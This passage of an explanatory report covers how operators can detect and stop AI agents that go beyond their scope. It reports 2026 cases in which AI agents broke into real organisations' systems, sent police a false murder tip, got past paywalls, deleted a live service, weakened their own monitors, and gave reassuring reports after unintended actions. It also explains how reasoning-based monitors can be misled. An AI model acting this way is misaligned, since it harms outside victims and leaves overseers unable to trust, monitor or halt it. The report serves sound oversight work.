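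The same review found activity affecting three other Australian public bodies, some of which was hard to classify. Agents used an exposed access key to query a health reporting system in Victoria, but OpenAI could not tell how much of the information the state had meant to make available. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents tried and failed to get around access controls, and the material they did download appears to have been public. An operator can see from its own records what its agent requested, but may still have to ask the other party whether the agent had any right to it.

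### Anthropic's tests

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began reviewing its own records in July 2026 and disclosed at the end of that month that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* explains that Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked the same company's website in four separate runs, yet the case was discovered only through the review.

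Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that the earliest of the three cases dated from April. Since the review began in July, that case must have gone undetected for two to four months. Anthropic notified the affected organisations.

In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, from January, and notified the affected organisation. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible and tried eight times to leave it, but the test gave it no way out. It then found a real organisation's machine on the internet, mistook it for part of the exercise and attacked it. Anyone monitoring for agents that repeatedly try to abandon a task might have looked at this run before the attack began.

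At 11.27 p.m. on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder by submitting a form on a police website, without any break-in. It claimed to remember seeing someone who matched the description, but the page contained no description of a suspect. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. Anthropic had told it never to log in, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. An explicit ban would have been clearer, but an operator can surely be taken to imply a ban on inventing evidence in a murder case.

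Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026) dates the notification to 8 October. The dates may differ because the company and the police met on 8 October, according to the police in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

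The investigators had not noticed the tip either, because their website had flagged it as spam and never forwarded it. This kept them from following a false lead, but it also meant that nobody had a reason to ask where the tip had come from. Anthropic ended the automated test only after finding the tip.

The order in which Anthropic searched its records probably added to the 72 days. ITmedia reports that the review first focused on cybersecurity tests in which the internet was supposed to be off, then expanded to tests on live websites. The tip concerned a kind of test that the first search was not designed to cover.

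The wider search also found a case from internal use. An Anthropic researcher's Claude Mythos 5 found a way to query a state agency's paid database without paying, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Anthropic considers this and the other cases it published on 9 October, including the false tip, much less serious than the earlier break-ins.

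### Cases with fewer dates

The UK AI Security Institute was the operator but not the developer when it tested Claude Mythos 5. On 28 July it detected unauthorised activity on the internet, and it ended and isolated the runs within an hour. It reported the case on 4 August, according to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* (2026). The hour is counted from detection, so it excludes any time the activity went unnoticed. It is still an encouraging response time for an organisation running someone else's model. The Institute's staff may also have had more reason to watch because they had chosen to allow internet access.

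In September, Google confirmed a case from May involving its Gemini model. The gap of about four months may be much longer than the time it took to detect the incident, because a company can know about an incident long before confirming it publicly. Axios reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Meta, too, said its models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests.

A December 2025 incident at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, is closer to commercial deployment. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, a coding agent that Amazon also sells to customers, make changes to a live system. According to the newspaper, the agent decided to delete and rebuild the system, which led to a 13-hour interruption. Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access permissions, and that the interruption affected one service in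 one region of mainland China.

Those accounts are compatible, because an engineer can give an agent too much access and the agent can then use it for something nobody wanted. Amazon's answer is about who was at fault, and it fairly points out that a person with the same permissions could have done the same damage. It does not settle whether the engineers could have stopped the agent in time. This was technically internal use, because Amazon's own staff were running the agent, but the agent was working on a service that customers depended on.

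### The lags compared

| Case | Setting | First unauthorised action | Operator's recognition | Detection lag | Notification lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Test | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days | Same day |
| OpenAI and the Medicare portal | Test | 19 June | By 12 August | 54 days | 29 days |
| Anthropic and the Philadelphia police | Test | 18 July | 28 September | 72 days | 9 days |
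| Anthropic and three organisations | Test | April, for the earliest | July | 2 to 4 months, for the earliest | Unclear |
| Anthropic and a fourth organisation | Test | January | By September | Up to about 8 months | Unclear |
| UK AI Security Institute | Test | Unclear | 28 July | Unclear | 7 days, to publication |
| Google's Gemini | Unclear | May | By September | Up to about 4 months | Unclear |
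| AWS | Internal use on a live service | December 2025 | During the outage | At most 13 hours | Unclear |

Most of the incidents that operators recognised within days had broken something or provoked a victim. An AWS service stopped working. OpenAI had an outage on 4 July, an attack on its own systems on 19 July, and a victim that was already investigating. By contrast, the Medicare portal kept working, and the false tip sat in a spam folder. An operator that waits for complaints will therefore tend to find the most disruptive incidents and miss the quiet ones that might have warned of them.

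Live monitoring was quick when it worked. OpenAI's tool raised its alert on 27 June, one day after agents gained administrator access to the package service. The company took another 23 days to connect its agents to an attack on an outsider. For much of that time, people had already seen evidence of a problem, so OpenAI needed a rule about when to stop, and a more sensitive alarm might have made little difference.

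OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they receive one of the most serious alerts about it and cannot conclusively dismiss the alert within 30 minutes. This makes pausing the default, whereas on 27 June the staff needed a reason to stop the run. The new rule will sometimes interrupt harmless work. A laboratory can usually repeat an evaluation, but a business may find it harder to halt its purchasing every time someone is unsure about an alert.

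Retrospective review found the incidents that caused no visible trouble. Information Age reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data, with around 7,000 dedicated processors. Wexcombe has a far smaller budget but only one purchasing agent, so a person could read a sample of the agent's trajectories every week if the hosting firm supplied them. The interval between reviews matters more than their size, because even a flawless quarterly review can leave an incident undiscovered for three months.

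A victim's own investigation can greatly shorten the lag, but only if the victim notices something and can work out whom to call. Hugging Face is a technology company with security staff who recognised an attack and kept evidence of it. Services Australia and the Philadelphia police noticed nothing until the company responsible told them, and they waited longer for that news than Hugging Face did. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day it found the credentials because it needed them cancelled, and the conversation led to the discovery. The companies had no such urgent reason to contact the victims who suspected nothing, although three cases are too few to establish a pattern.

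### Why the published cases are not a fair sample

These cases came to light largely because a few developers reviewed their own records after one spectacular incident. The number of incidents found at each company therefore partly reflects how thoroughly it searched and which kinds of test it checked first.

Only some of what the companies found is public. According to Information Age, OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about security incidents involving its agents, and the table includes two of them. Anthropic has kept most of the organisations in its October report confidential at their request. The cases are also not independent. All four of Anthropic's break-ins happened in evaluations built by the same outside partner, so one configuration problem may account for several rows of the table.

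The lags are biased too. The table leaves out incidents that nobody has detected, so the longest lags are missing. As companies read further back, they may find older incidents with longer lags, as Anthropic did with the case from January. But an operator that blocks an unauthorised action within minutes has little to announce, so many such cases may be unpublished.

The tests were also unusually likely to cause trouble. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board were among these. In preliminary experiments, giving the models the instructions and software that OpenAI's coding customers use reduced their tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task to less than 1% of its earlier level. OpenAI was measuring its own product, but the result gives some reason to expect fewer break-ins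 in commercial use.

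## Which of the operator's own records give warning?

Anthropic's records contained evidence of three break-ins before anyone at the company knew of them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff began reviewing transcripts on 23 July, halted all cyber evaluations that day, and had found all three incidents by the next day. The company accepts that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped expose the problem sooner, and that it could have reviewed the transcripts and network logs more thoroughly.

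An operator that wants to do better needs to know where an agent leaves records and how much each kind of record can prove.

### Five kinds of record

Suppose Wexcombe's purchasing agent is only allowed to compare quotes, but at two in the morning it opens a trade account with an unfamiliar timber merchant. The model's written reasoning may contain a plan to open the account. The harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, logs a call to a tool that fills in web forms. The host, the machine all this runs on, starts a browser. The network log records a connection to the merchant's website, and Wexcombe's finance system then logs that the agent's account has added a supplier.

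Each of these layers has its own warning signs, and each sign can have an innocent cause.

| Layer | Possible sign of a departure from scope | Innocent cause of the same sign | Who holds the record if a vendor hosts the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model outputs and reasoning | A plan to do something outside the task | The model considers an option and then rejects it | Vendor |
| Harness | Calls to a tool the task does not need, or repeated refused calls | An update renamed a tool | Vendor |
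| Host | A program or scheduled job that no tool call explains | Routine maintenance | Vendor |
| Network | A connection to an unapproved destination | A supplier moved its website | Vendor for outgoing traffic, customer for connections to its own systems |
| Accounts and credentials | A new access grant, or a login to a system outside the task | An employee is using the same account | Customer, for its own systems |

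NIST, NSA and CISA devote two of their ten practices to detection, one on monitoring for unexpected activity and one on validating and securing the monitors. In National Law Review's summary, an operator should define each agent's intended boundary and scope of action, then monitor the model, harness, host and network layers. Parnes objects that this list leaves out the accounts, tokens and access grants through which a deployed agent acts. The omission matters more to Wexcombe, which may have little besides account, token and access records, than to a laboratory, which has records from all four layers.

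The layers also differ in how much detail they contain. Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents* (2026) reports a claim by Sysdig, a security company, that about seven processes are visible from the core of the operating system for every action an agent logs. Sysdig sells a product that monitors those processes, and the ratio surely varies, but some gap is to be expected because a single command can start many smaller steps. The agent's log is therefore a summary. The host's log is more complete but harder to read, since most of the extra processes are routine.

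If a buyer and the agent share a login, the purchasing system's account records don't show which of them placed an order. Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer About Every AI* recommends giving each agent its own identity and a named owner, and having separate software, rather than the model, decide whether to allow an action and record the decision. Wexcombe can cheaply give each agent an identity and an owner, and from then on it can attribute every entry in its own logs.

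Combining records from several companies is harder. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, list logging across distributed infrastructure among the difficulties they found. Their report, numbered NIST AI 800-4, draws on three workshops held in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. It divides monitoring into six categories:

- **Functionality:** whether the system still works as intended.
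- **Operational:** whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure.
- **Human factors:** whether the system is of high quality and transparent to people.
- **Security:** whether it is safe from attack and misuse.
- **Compliance:** whether it follows the relevant rules.
- **Large-scale impacts:** whether it benefits people more widely.

The unauthorised trade account could belong under functionality, security or compliance, so three teams might each assume that another was looking for it. Rao and colleagues also report that it is hard to detect drift (a gradual change in behaviour), identify deceptive behaviour and share information about incidents. They leave open how often to monitor and how much of the work to automate. The workshops took place before the 2026 incidents, and the report is mainly meant to document problems. MeriTalk reports that NIST may now update its guidance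 on managing logs.

### How much each sign proves

Some signs show directly that an agent has left its authorised scope, while others only give a reason to look more closely.

| Strength | Sign | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | An action outside a written boundary | Whether someone instructed it |
| Direct | Use of a decoy credential | Whether the agent, an employee or an intruder used it |
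| Direct | New activity after a stop order | Whether the order reached the system |
| Moderate | Repeated attempts at something the harness refuses | Whether a tool is broken |
| Moderate | An order or process that no logged tool call explains | Whether the logging is incomplete |
| Weak | Unusual volume or timing | Whether the work itself has changed |
| A claim only | The agent's own account of what it did | Nearly everything, until another record confirms it |

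In Anthropic's tests, Claude should have had no internet access, so any connection to an outside machine showed that something was wrong, whatever the amount of traffic. One model went on to scan roughly 9,000 targets, but the first connection would have been enough evidence. That connection would not have shown who was at fault. People had misconfigured the environment, and the models' conduct had to be judged separately.

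Agents also depart from their boundaries less often when those boundaries are written down for them. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) describes Siren, a set of more than 1,700 simulated scenarios in which Anthropic gave models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) and left something useful outside. Recent Claude models reached outside, tried to, or looked outside in 21 to 32% of cases, though they rarely misused what they found. When the instructions described the sandbox and its rules, the rate fell to about 2% or less. Because Anthropic designed the scenarios to be tempting, the percentages don't show how often this happens in ordinary work, but the difference between them is more informative. An agent that looks in an unlocked folder may not know that the folder is off limits, but this explanation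 is much weaker if the operator has told it so.

A decoy, which the agencies call a canary, is a file or login that no legitimate task requires. Wexcombe might leave a false finance password in a folder that the purchasing agent has no reason to open, and set an alarm for any attempt to log in with it. Anthropic recommends a similar method in *Containing AI agents with honeytokens* (2026) to detect and stop agents that exceed their scope. False alarms should be rare, although a curious employee or a security scan could cause one. A decoy covers only the place where someone put it, so if nobody touches it for a year, Wexcombe has learned very little about what the agent did elsewhere.

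An action counts as activity after a stop order only if the agent began it after the order reached the system. A payment that the agent issued at 5.59 does not count, for example, though it may clear at 6.05, after a stop order at 6.00.

Unusual volume or timing is weak evidence because the normal pattern keeps changing. Wexcombe buys more timber before Christmas, and a merchant's sale may prompt thirty orders in an hour. The agent can also change by picking up a new skill or connection halfway through a job, as Sysdig points out. Parnes recommends that customers establish a baseline for each agent in their own audit logs and set alerts for deviations. This is worthwhile if the operator treats a deviation as a reason to read the trajectory, not as a finding. Still, according to Infosecurity Magazine, unusual data leaving a test system alerted the UK AI Security Institute to the incident that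 it contained within an hour.

How strongly a sign indicates that an agent has left its scope is separate from how serious the consequences could be. An agent that opens a brochure in the wrong folder has certainly left its scope, but the consequences are minor. A large transfer of customer records at three in the morning might be a backup, but the operator should probably stop it before investigating, because nobody can retrieve the data once it has left the system.

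### Why the agent's own account is only a claim

An agent's closing report is often the only record a busy manager reads. In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, Paul Cragg of the security firm NormCyber warns that an agent sometimes takes an action nobody intended and then reports that the task went fine. The agent may do this without lying, if it completed the task and had no reason to think the side effect was worth mentioning.

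The reasoning a model writes while working is more detailed, but it is still the model's own description. Anthropic relied on this reasoning in July, when it suggested that its models had attacked real companies because they believed they were in a simulation. Anthropic later withdrew that explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said.

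The change of mind came from experiments on the run in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. Researchers restarted the model from points partway through the run and made it clearer that the environment was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions did not change meaningfully until the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed individual results from the run to separate copies of the model, without the earlier context, and these copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in a way that favoured continuing the task.

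The same problem can affect an automated monitor that reads the reasoning. Anthropic tested new monitors of this kind on its three main incidents and found that they would have caught two but missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, caught this kind of behaviour reliably. Anthropic was testing its own monitors on incidents it already understood, so these results probably overstate how well the monitors work.

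Reasoning is still worth keeping and reading. Anthropic learned from it that Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised its target as a real company and continued anyway, which the network log alone could not have shown. An admission in the reasoning, such as a plan to use someone else's password, is a good reason to open an investigation, but an operator should not close one because of a reassurance, such as a statement that everything is permitted.

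### Seven indicators and a scale for the whole field

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take a broader approach to warning signs. They borrow a method from intelligence agencies, which list in advance the signs that a threat is approaching and then watch for evidence of each. Their seven indicators are:

- **Scheming:** the system covertly pursues goals its operator does not share while appearing to comply.
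- **Manipulation:** it exploits vulnerable people, or coordinates with other AI systems to get around human control.
- **Deception:** it systematically creates false beliefs in people.
- **Self-preserving behaviour:** it acts to avoid shutdown, correction or replacement.
- **Unauthorised resource acquisition:** it obtains access, permissions or help beyond its limits.
- **Goal misgeneralisation:** it competently pursues an unintended goal that happened to succeed in training.
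- **Model and behaviour drift:** it gradually loses the intended behaviour over successive periods of use.

Wexcombe could establish unauthorised resource acquisition from a single entry in its finance system, because the agent had no permission to open the trade account. It could look for drift by comparing this month's trajectories with last year's. The remaining five are much harder to establish from logs because they depend largely on what the system was aiming at or what it led people to believe. For a single operator, these indicators are more useful for classifying an incident after an investigation than for raising an alarm.

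The same report sets out warning levels from 0 to 5.

| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators in research, testing or production |
| 1 | Indicators only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated production incidents, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3 | Multiple production incidents with a consistent pattern across deployments or uses |
| 4 | Widespread production incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
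| 5 | Fundamental compromise of control mechanisms, ineffective corrections, and harm at scale with few ways to contain it |

These levels mostly describe the state of the field. Wexcombe could have a well-controlled agent while the world is at Level 4, or an agent it cannot stop while the world is at Level 1. Only some of the criteria for the highest levels, such as several indicators appearing in one case, could apply to a single company's incident.

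Even for the field as a whole, the scale is hard to apply to the events of 2026. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues wrote in February that all seven indicators had already appeared in both research and production, which rules out Levels 0 and 1. The later Hugging Face attack began in a controlled test, the setting that defines Level 1, but it reached a real company's servers and arguably caused the measurable harm of Level 4. Verma, a co-author of the report, argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (2026) that, across the field, the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI systems can do.

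The levels can still help an operator by giving a rough idea of how common incidents are, which strongly affects what an alarm means.

### Why most alarms are false

Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The three incidents it found involved six of these runs. A monitor that caught 90% of runs like those six and wrongly flagged 0.1% of normal ones would flag about five of the six (0.9 × 6 = 5.4), along with about 141 of the roughly 141,000 normal runs (0.001 × 141,000 = 141).

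The monitor wrongly flags only one normal run in a thousand, but normal runs outnumber abnormal ones by more than 23,000 to one, so only about one alert in 27 would be genuine. A person who has dismissed twenty alerts in a row may well dismiss the next without much thought, even if it is genuine, as OpenAI's alert of 27 June was.

A second check can help a great deal. Suppose it is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently.

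| Arrangement | Genuine runs flagged, out of 6 | Normal runs flagged | Share of alerts that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 5.4 | 141 | About 4% |
| Two monitors, and both must agree | 4.9 | 0.14 | About 97% |
| Two monitors, and either is enough | 5.9 | 282 | About 2% |

Requiring the two monitors to agree removes nearly all the false alarms but misses about one genuine run in five. An operator could reasonably use both arrangements, with the system pausing the agent automatically if the monitors agree and a person reading the trajectory if only one raises an alert.

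These figures depend on the checks being independent. If both monitors read the model's reasoning, they may both accept the same wrong explanation, so the second adds little. Two checks are more likely to be independent if they read records from different layers, such as the harness log and the merchant's order confirmations. According to National Law Review, the agencies recommend that in investigations, people verify key facts and models from a different family than the original cross-check them. The same reasoning supports using a different model family for monitoring.

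Anthropic later widened its review to roughly 481 million transcripts. At that scale, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce about 481,000 false alerts. The first scan looked for simple signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. This was a sensible way to cover so much material, but Claude may have shared some blind spots with the Claude models it was judging.

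Six is also a lower bound. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts with internet access, which staff found in August while assembling material for METR, an outside evaluation organisation. One of these contained the fourth incident, which brought the total to seven runs. The wider search found no other cases of similar or greater severity, though it may have missed some. The count also includes only runs in which a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. It leaves out runs in which a model reached the internet and tried but failed to break in, as well as other unauthorised conduct, such as the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

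Wexcombe should not expect a rate of six in 141,006 either, since Anthropic had told the models to break into systems. But Wexcombe can adapt the calculation. If its agent carries out 200 tasks a week, the same monitor would produce about ten false alarms a year, which is few enough for someone to investigate each one properly. A small operator is therefore more likely to forget why the alarm matters, after years of only false alarms, than to receive more alerts than it can handle.

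### When the monitor is silent

When a monitor that catches 90% of incidents raises no alert on a task, the odds that the task went wrong fall to about a tenth of what they were. If the monitor has stopped working, the lack of an alert is no evidence either way. A dashboard looks the same in both cases, so the operator needs a separate way to check that the monitor is working.

A monitor can fail for ordinary reasons, such as a full disk, an expired password, or a change to the vendor's log format that leaves the monitoring software unable to read the logs. The agent can also cause the failure. Parnes notes that agents have in the past weakened their own monitors, and the agents at OpenAI had obtained credentials for the company's monitoring sensors. The operator usually can't tell at first which kind of failure it has, and in the meantime it can't see what the agent is doing. Under the practical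 standard of effective control, this is already a problem, because nobody can interrupt an action in time without knowing about it.

The agencies also call for shutdown policies that cover monitor outages and tampering as well as unintended activity by the agent, according to The Vanguard USA. They want operators to make sure agents cannot reach the monitoring processes or logs, and to have both people and AI systems test the monitors for weaknesses. A laboratory that automatically pauses its agent during an outage loses some computing time. Wexcombe might prefer to let its agent keep comparing quotes but block orders and payments until the monitor is working again, and then review whatever happened during the gap.

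Wexcombe can detect a monitoring outage inexpensively. The monitor can send a signal every few minutes, and a separate system can raise an alarm if the signal stops. Wexcombe can also create a harmless test event each morning, such as an order to a fictitious supplier that the purchasing system will reject, and check that the expected alert arrives. It can also compare order counts. If the purchasing system contains forty orders from the agent's account and the vendor's log contains only thirty-seven, someone should find out what happened to the missing three before the agent places another order.

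## How can an operator check that its people could still stop the system?

Wexcombe could have a reliable monitor and a long record without incidents and still be unable to stop its agent. If the agent has never misbehaved, nobody has needed the stop command. Meanwhile, the one employee who knew the procedure may have left, or the agent may have gained a helper that the command doesn't stop.

People can also lose the habit of intervening. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 14 specialists in fields such as security, investigations and AI safety, reports that as agents prove useful, operators read their output less critically, lose track of what the agents have done, and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to give up. Interviews cannot establish how often this happens, but all of it can happen without a recorded incident.

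### Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost control of an automated trading system that did not use AI. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set out the facts in an order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

In 2003 Knight stopped using one function of the software that sent its orders to the market, but left the code on its servers. The function counted the shares it had traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the program. After that the old function would no longer stop when an order was filled, but Knight did not retest it. The fault did no harm for seven years because nobody used the function.

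In late July 2012 a Knight technician installed new code on seven of the eight servers and missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work. From about 8.01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the order software and an error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Once the market opened at 9.30, customer orders triggered the old function on the eighth server, which sent new orders continuously.

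Senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but the monitoring tool did not display limits, and exceeding a limit did not stop the trading. Technicians searched for the cause while the system stayed connected to the market. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers began running the old function too.

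The orders continued for about 45 minutes. In that time, Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. It eventually lost more than $460 million, or over $10 million a minute.

Knight had reviewed its controls the year before. According to the SEC, the review mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the order software malfunctioned. Staff also had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. A stop drill might not have uncovered the broken function, but it would have made Knight decide in advance who could disconnect the software and how many minutes of uncertainty to allow before doing so.

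### Article 14 and the Japanese criteria

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to give the people overseeing it a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. A safe state matters because an abrupt halt can leave work half done. If Wexcombe's agent stops after cancelling one timber order but before placing its replacement, the factory runs out of oak.

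The overseers must be able to notice anomalies, interpret the system's output correctly, override or reverse it, and decide not to use the system in a particular situation. The article's term for relying too readily on a machine's output is "automation bias". The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no time limit for the halt and does not mention drills. A provider can supply a working stop button to a customer who has nobody available who is trained to use it. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft on testing deployed agents, that the Act requires human oversight without defining a scale of autonomy. The same wording therefore covers both a tool that drafts one email and an agent that runs all night.

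The *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), from Japan's AI Safety Institute, gives two criteria that an operator can apply to its own system. Observability is how far people can monitor, in real time, the basis for the system's decisions, its internal state and its data flows. Controllability is how far they can limit the effects of its autonomous behaviour as the situation requires. The Institute combines the two into four conditions, shown here with examples from Wexcombe.

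| | Wexcombe can contain the problem | Wexcombe cannot contain it |
|---|---|---|
| **Wexcombe can see the problem** | Ideal: staff block the ordering tool and let the agent go on comparing quotes | Limited control: staff watch the orders go out |
| **Wexcombe cannot see the problem** | Limited observation: staff shut everything down because they can't find the faulty part | Unmanaged: staff find out when the lorry arrives |

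The Institute illustrates the unmanaged case with a hypothetical warehouse where an agent reads a report containing a hidden instruction and ships goods in the middle of the night. Nobody notices until the shipment is complete. The model's developer insists that the model is normal, and the firm that supplied the agent can report only an "unexpected command". In the better version, software blocks the shipping instruction and leaves the agent's other work running.

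This emphasis on partial stops is useful because people hesitate to press a button that halts the whole business. But the Institute expects a second AI system to diagnose the fault and choose what to contain. An operator that adopted this arrangement would also need to test the second system.

### A stop drill, step by step

Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece about defence, describes a hypothetical military logistics system. An operator discovers unreliable data and suspends the system's authority to redirect shipments, and the screen confirms the order. But the system has delegated part of the work to a software agent, which keeps changing shipments through a separate service, and the deadline for cancelling them safely passes. A test that checked only for the on-screen confirmation would have counted this as a successful stop.

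Wexcombe could run a drill that would catch this. Wexcombe would first list the agent and everything that acts on its behalf, using Wexcombe's own account records as well as the vendor's description. The list would have five entries: the agent, two helper agents, a scheduled job and a queue of unsent orders. Wexcombe would then give them a realistic task with a fictitious supplier, since stopping an idle agent would prove little.

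At 10.00, whoever is on duty orders a stop, without help from the engineer who wrote the instructions. At 10.01, the vendor's screen shows that the agent has stopped. But Wexcombe measures the time from the order to the last action in any independent record, such as the purchasing system's log or the fictitious supplier's inbox. These records show that one helper kept placing orders until 10.12, when the vendor revoked its login. That was two minutes after Wexcombe's real merchant would have started cutting timber.

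Staff next try each credential to confirm that it no longer works. A process that restarts overnight could use a login that was left active. The Australian government's *Agentic AI addendum introduction* warns that agencies that fail to shut down an agent's resources securely risk lingering access and unintended activity. It calls for kill switches and rollback, so that people can halt the agent and restore the last known safe state.

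Wexcombe therefore tries to restore its records to how they stood at 10.00. Some actions are easier to undo than others. Hsu and colleagues grade 12 classes of agent action partly by reversibility, rating drafts as fully reversible, messages to outsiders as hard to reverse, and payments as irreversible. Actions that don't involve money can also be irreversible. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that removed another customer from a waiting list while booking gym classes for a user, and could not undo it.

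Finally, Wexcombe's buyers place the day's essential orders by hand. If they no longer know which merchant stocks which hinges, Wexcombe can't stop its agent without stopping the factory, and a manager under pressure will probably leave the agent running.

The drill gives four measures.

| Measure | Result | What the figure can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Time to stop against time to harm | 12 minutes against 10, a failure | The time people would need to notice the problem and decide to act |
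| Share of processes stopped in time | 4 of 5, or 80% | Processes missing from the list, or that the fifth was the one spending money |
| Share of actions reversed | 17 of 20, or 85% | That one of the other three was an email accepting a three-year contract |
| Share of essential orders placed by hand | 9 of 12, or 75% | That the drill took place on a quiet day |

Some drills should start with a planted warning sign, such as an order to an unapproved supplier, so that the measured time includes noticing the problem and deciding how to respond. Hsu and colleagues distinguish how long a person takes to acknowledge an agent's request to hand back a task from how long that person takes to be competently in control. For example, a buyer may answer the phone within a minute but need another twenty to work out what the agent has ordered.

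Wexcombe should fix whatever failed and retest it before restarting the agent. One of the ten practices from NIST, NSA and CISA is to verify containment before resuming. According to The Vanguard USA, this includes confirming that monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work.

### How many successful drills are enough?

Suppose Wexcombe repairs the fault and then completes 30 drills without a failure. If a stop fails with probability *p*, and the drills are independent, the chance of 30 successes in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 9.5%, so the 95% upper confidence limit on the true failure rate is about 10%. When no drill fails, dividing three by the number of drills gives approximately this limit.

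| Drills without a failure | Highest failure rate still compatible, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | about 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

With one failure in 30 drills, the upper limit rises to about 15%.

Whether 10% is tolerable depends on how often Wexcombe would need to stop the agent and how much damage a failed stop would do. If Wexcombe needed two emergency stops a year, a 10% failure rate would mean one failed stop every five years on average. A furniture maker might accept that, but a chemical plant operator surely would not.

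The calculation also assumes that the drills are alike and that the system stays the same. Thirty drills on weekday mornings with the same experienced buyer are very little evidence that someone could stop the system on a Sunday night. At one drill a month, Wexcombe would need two and a half years to complete thirty, and by then the vendor would probably have replaced the model. Eurasia Review recommends reassessment after any new model, tool, permission or change in delegation. It also warns against averages, which can conceal a dangerous delay. If nine stops take two minutes and the tenth takes forty, the average is under six minutes, but the tenth would miss a ten-minute deadline.

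A small company can avoid part of this problem by testing the technical steps automatically. Software could revoke a test agent's credentials every night and check that the purchasing system refuses them, which would produce 300 results within a year. Wexcombe would then need people only for a few full drills, which it should make difficult by holding them at night, during a vendor outage, or when the usual buyer is away.

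### When approval becomes a habit

Many operators also rely on a person to approve an agent's actions before they take effect, but reviewers may become less careful with practice.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for this change among people who review code written by AI agents for open-source projects. They followed 400 reviewers, each with at least ten reviews, through 11,429 reviews over seven months, and compared each person's earlier reviews with their later ones. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews that requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. When they divided the reviews into ten groups by the reviewer's experience, the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the least experienced group to 0.79 in the most experienced.

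Reviewers probably didn't become more lenient overall, because in the same projects the approval rate for code written by people fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June. The agents' submissions also hardly changed in size, so reviewers weren't simply receiving easier work.

Yu and colleagues think habituation fits the evidence best but do not claim to have proved it. They had no direct measure of the quality of the agents' code, and the agents received updates during the period. The fall in comments is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a reviewer who approves good code has less to comment on. Reviewers were still approving well under half of what they saw, so they were not approving everything automatically. The study is good evidence that reviewers' behaviour changes with experience, but not that they let more mistakes past.

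In the interviews and survey behind *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they had become less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review under time pressure. The study concludes that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

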